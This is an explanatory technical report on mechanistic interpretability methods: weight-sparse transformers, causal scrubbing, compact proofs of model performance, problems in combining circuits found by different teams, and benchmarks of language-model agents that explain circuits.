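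The list circuit nevertheless predicted behaviour on inputs outside the original task. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average, and when given one, the complete model did close nested lists incorrectly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Very long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may use a similar method.

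### The cost of sparse weights

Making a model sparser at a fixed size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current hardware is built for multiplying full matrices. Gao and colleagues conclude that the approach is unlikely ever to produce a model as capable as the leading ones.

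They also tried to explain existing models by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Ideally, every mixture of layers from the two models should work, but as with VPD, there are too many combinations to check. The researchers trained only on those that switch between the models once, because there were also too many to train on.

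Sparse weights don't guarantee that circuits can be joined. Gao and colleagues tested each circuit by setting all the units outside it to their average values, which covers only one of the possible combinations of values. A stricter test would let each outside unit take any value it has on real text. In early experiments, they found this test much harder to pass. Some concepts were also still spread over several units that had other uses, especially in more complex tasks.

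*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, examines single weights instead of circuits. It covers one of OpenAI's sparse models, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had an understandable role of their own, far more than in the ordinary models. Descriptions of single weights would not have to start from a task, which avoids one obstacle to combining circuits, but they would still have to account for how the weights act together. The paper also suggests using the same procedure on ordinary models once researchers can divide those models' weights into interpretable parts. VPD's subcomponents are one candidate, if they can be made robust enough.

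## Checking and joining explanations made by different researchers or agents

Two teams can be unable to join their circuits, even when each circuit passes all its tests, because they tested them under different conditions. Each team therefore needs to record the prompts it used, the replacement values in its ablations, its units, the inputs it assumed for its circuit, and what the circuit doesn't explain.

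### What each team needs to record

The prompts matter because a circuit found on one version of a task may fail on another. Rai and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's circuits for naming the object in a box changed gradually with the object's position in the list. The Jaccard index was 0.60–0.76 between circuits for neighbouring positions, but only 0.41 between those for the first and eighth positions. Recording only the name of the task would lose this information, so teams should also keep the prompts.

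Replacement values also affect what an ablation tests. Suppose a component outputs 9 on half the prompts and 11 on the other half. Replacing its output with 0 or with the average, 10, gives later layers a value they never normally receive. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, recommends using the component's output on another prompt, chosen at random. Later layers then receive a 9 or an 11 as usual, but the value carries no information about the current prompt. This tests whether the task needs the information in the component's output, rather than whether the model could run without the component. If two teams have used different replacements, one of them has to repeat its measurements.

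Teams need to describe their circuits in the same units. If one team lists attention heads and the other lists dictionary features, they can't easily tell whether their circuits overlap. Even two lists of features are hard to compare unless they come from the same dictionary, because dictionaries trained from different random starting points can contain different features.

Most circuits also rely on parts outside them. The test of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, for example, left every MLP block in place. If another team's circuit contains one of those blocks, ablating that circuit also removes something the IOI circuit depends on. Each team should therefore list the parts it left running and the signals its circuit uses from them.

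An average faithfulness score is not enough to show what a circuit leaves unexplained. Two circuits that each miss 10% of a behaviour might miss the same 10% or different parts, and their errors might cancel or reinforce each other. A useful record would include the prompts on which the circuit did worst and any of its parts whose roles are unknown.

### Predicting the effect of removing two circuits

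This example uses invented numbers. Team 1 has found circuit A and Team 2 has found circuit B in the same model. Each circuit has passed its own faithfulness test, and one attention head, S, belongs to both. The teams agree to use the same 500 prompts, to score by logit difference, and to ablate components by replacing their outputs with those from random other prompts. The intact model scores 4.0.

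| Heads ablated | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| All of circuit A | 1.5 |
| All of circuit B | 1.2 |
| Only the shared head S | 0.5 |
| Both circuits | 3.1 |

If the heads do not interact, the drop from ablating both circuits should be

drop(A) + drop(B) − drop(S) = 1.5 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 2.2

The subtraction avoids counting S twice. The measured drop is 3.1, so the prediction is too low by 0.9, which is 29% of the measured drop. Neither team has made a mistake. One possible explanation is that a head in B makes up for the loss of A. The teams could check this by measuring each of B's heads with A already ablated.

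Suppose the teams find such a head and add its backup role to their joint account. The account now gives the right answer of 3.1, but they have fitted it to that measurement. To test it, they would need to predict something new, such as the effect of ablating A and just one head from B, or of ablating both circuits on new prompts. They should also check that the account predicts better than adding the separate drops. Even if the first prediction of 2.2 had been right, the teams would need to test several combinations, because interactions with opposite signs could have cancelled.

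### Attempts to merge circuits

Published attempts to merge circuits have mostly tested what the merged circuit can do by itself, which is an easier question. *Circuit Compositions* (2024), Mondorf and colleagues' study of string-editing tasks, found that some merged circuits could do tasks that neither original could. But merging can also reduce accuracy. At reversing a string, the reversal circuit was up to 96% accurate and the swap circuit was 27% accurate, while the two merged were 45% accurate.

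*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) studies two-step tasks, such as "(61−45)×45=". It merges the circuits for subtraction and multiplication, then measures how much the merged circuit overlaps with a circuit found for the whole calculation. Even a large overlap wouldn't show that the subtraction circuit passes its answer, 16, to the multiplication circuit in a form that circuit can use, because the comparison only covers which parts the circuits contain.

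Another option is to keep the explanations separate and switch between them depending on the input. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) does this for GPT-2 small on arithmetic and logic tasks. Its combined model leaves the internal steps unexplained for inputs that no explanation fits. At each level of faithfulness, it explained more examples than any single explanation could. However, switching doesn't help when two mechanisms run at once on the same prompt.

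There appears to be no published study from 2026 that merges independently found circuits and predicts the effect of ablating them together. The closest result is from Rai and colleagues, who showed that a circuit found on a mixture of two tasks can be faithful to both. Across their task pairs, models and search methods, 88–99% of the edges in such a circuit also appeared in at least one of the two single-task circuits. Merging the single-task circuits might therefore capture most of the edges needed for both tasks. But the researchers searched for the mixed circuit from scratch, and each of their prompts involved only one of the tasks.

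### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary faithfulness test ablates the parts that an explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing also tests what the explanation claims about the parts it includes. It needs a dataset, a measure of the behaviour (usually the loss), and a hypothesis. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of what that computation is supposed to mean, and a list of which parts of the two graphs correspond.

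In Redwood Research's example, the model receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either test succeeded. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part in the hypothesis, choose another input on which that part should have the same meaning. For part A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 8 and 5 are both greater than 3.
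3. Give the parts that should be irrelevant their values from a random input.
4. Continue back to the start of the model, run it with all the replacements in place, and measure the loss.

If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should hardly matter. The researchers report the result as

performance recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss)

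One study split its explanation of a small transformer, which decides whether a string of brackets is balanced, into three claims. Claim 1 was that three attention heads supply the answer. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Claim 2 explained how the first two heads get their information, and claim 3 explained how the third head gets its information.

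| Claims tested together | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The first two hypotheses fall short by 12 and 16 points, and the full hypothesis by 28, which is their sum. Both pairs include claim 1, so if claim 1 causes any of the shortfall, the sum counts that part twice, and the full hypothesis does worse than the separate errors would predict. A single run of the full hypothesis can combine values from 51 different inputs, with replacements several layers deep, so an error in one value can affect everything computed from it.

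Causal scrubbing can also help researchers improve an explanation. A simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of the performance. Researchers then revised the account to let information take additional routes, for instance by letting a head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and it recovered 86%.

A high score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small suppress name copying, so an explanation that ignores them can score too well on prompts where copying gives the right answer. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. When the researchers tried a more flexible version, they found several ways to define the union of two explanations and no obvious reason to prefer one, so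 anyone joining explanations with that version would first have to choose a definition.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later commented that the poor scores were part of the reason the team gave up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had passed the test quite well.

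*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a related theory, in which a good explanation is a simpler algorithm that faithfully represents the model. Researchers test the explanation by changing a value in the algorithm and the matching activation in the model, then checking whether both outputs change in the same way. Causal scrubbing makes only changes that should have no effect, so the causal abstraction test is closer to the two-circuit example, where the teams had to predict how much the output would change.

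### Compact proofs of performance

Causal scrubbing tries a random sample of replacements, so it may miss the ones that do the most damage. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, sought a guarantee that covers every possible input. They turned an explanation into a program, C, that reads the weights of a model M and calculates a minimum accuracy. They then proved that, for any model with the same architecture,

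C(M) ≤ average accuracy of M over all inputs

The program uses the worst case for any part whose function the explanation doesn't describe. A good explanation should therefore give a high lower bound from a short calculation.

In one study, researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In each model, the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The researchers compared proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees.

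| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the model's three routes from input to output separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention rises with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

They also measured what each proof left unexplained, by counting the free values needed to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation's structure is right. The count fell from about a billion for the first proof to about 16,000 for the second.

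Checking parts separately can weaken a guarantee even if each check is exact. Suppose one part outputs y and another outputs −y, where y can be 0 or 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and −10, gives −10. That would require y to be 0 and 10 at the same time. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving most of the shared variation into one of the two calculations before taking the minimums. Without this step, the guarantee in the last row of the table would fall from 70.2% to 34.9%.

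### How small errors grow along a chain

As a general rule, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) requires separate tests of the components and the whole. An explanation that describes every component accurately may still describe the whole model badly, because errors can compound from one component to the next.

Gross and colleagues measured how severe this can be in a model where a product of four matrices determines how much the attention head attends to each number. The explanation covers the main pattern in each matrix and leaves a remainder that looks like noise. In one trained model, multiplying the four remainders shows that they change the difference between any two attention scores by less than 1.85. But a short proof has to avoid this multiplication, so it needs a limit based on each matrix separately.

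One such limit uses the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector. These factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4 for the four remainders. Multiplying them together, and by √2 because two scores are compared, gives a limit of about 43. This assumes that each matrix outputs exactly the vector that the next one stretches most, which isn't true of the real matrices. Using a measure of overall size instead takes less computation but gives a limit of 2,732.

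Raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 7 on average, in the same units as the errors. The true error of 1.85 is too small to cancel that increase. An error of 43 could make the head attend more to a number six below the largest than to the largest itself, and an error of 2,732 could outweigh the difference between 0 and 63 several times over. A proof that allows for such a large error guarantees almost nothing, even though the model is nearly always right.

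Gross and colleagues reduced the limit to 5.67 by removing more of the structure from each matrix and comparing entries within rows. Better knowledge of how the parts fit together can therefore prevent some of the compounding. But the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise fails to build up across layers. In that case, people could understand every part of a model quite well and still have no short proof about the whole. The researchers suggest that guarantees about typical cases might be easier to achieve than those about the worst case.

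Later work has extended the formal approach without solving this problem for language models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations from any method. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to find circuits that provably match a model throughout a continuous region of inputs, or while the replacement activations vary over a continuous range. Its experiments are on vision models. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues argue that comparing or combining explanations objectively requires a formal framework. In their framework, an explanation must divide the model into parts and give those parts meanings in a way that is consistent with the model's observed behaviour. The framework also scores explanations for faithfulness and complexity.

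### Agents as circuit explainers

Agents, which are language models that write and run their own code, could produce local explanations much faster than people can. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested how good those explanations are. Their benchmark contains 84 small circuits with 163 components, whose roles are known because the circuits come from human-written programs. The models are from InterpBench, an earlier collection whose developers retrained compiled models to give them more natural weights. Khan and colleagues added descriptions of the components' roles and left out IOI, since an agent might remember the published answer.

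Each agent receives a circuit and some examples of its inputs and outputs. It observes a component, proposes a role for it, and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, the agent can try again, with a limit of three attempts. It then assigns the component to one of five categories and describes what the whole circuit does. The last two rows of the table come from human ratings of 17 components, on a scale from 0 to 2.

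| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category for a component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Hypothesis fits the observations | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Test would properly check the hypothesis | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

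All four models were better at proposing a plausible role than at designing a test of it. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most reliable code but often tested only part of its hypothesis. These were recent models in spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

An agent can also get the right answer without testing it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It described the task correctly in about 77% of cases, as often as the structured agent did. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. Someone who received only the explanations couldn't tell which had experimental support, so agents should also hand over their code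 and any failed tests.

The agents' benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well they explained a circuit in an ordinary language model. Khan and colleagues gave three of the agents a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored best at describing components on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activity was related to the answer. The test covered only one circuit, but that circuit includes backup heads, which make this mistake easy.

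### Many analyses in parallel

Running more agents would produce more explanations, but it wouldn't test how they combine. A hundred agents could each verify one circuit and leave all 4,950 pairs of circuits untested. Errors would also accumulate. If an agent assigns each component to the right category 79% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will categorise all ten components of a circuit correctly only about 9% of the time.

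Khan and colleagues' procedure has no step for testing combinations. The agent studies and intervenes on only one component at a time. At the end, it writes a short description of how information passes between components, but the researchers didn't score this description. The circuits also have fewer than two components on average, so the benchmark offers few chances to test joint explanations. A benchmark for joining explanations could give an agent two finished explanations and score how well it predicts, before running the experiment, what happens when both circuits are changed.

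No attempt to automate the analysis of a whole language model appears to have been published in 2026. Existing agents work on smaller pieces. For example, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that finds single features in Gemma 2 models and revises its explanations after testing them on new prompts. Its explanations were better than those a model wrote in one attempt. It isn't clear that agents benefit much yet from looking inside models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that current mechanistic tools don't give interpretability agents clear gains, and that some agents rely on a model's behaviour alone.
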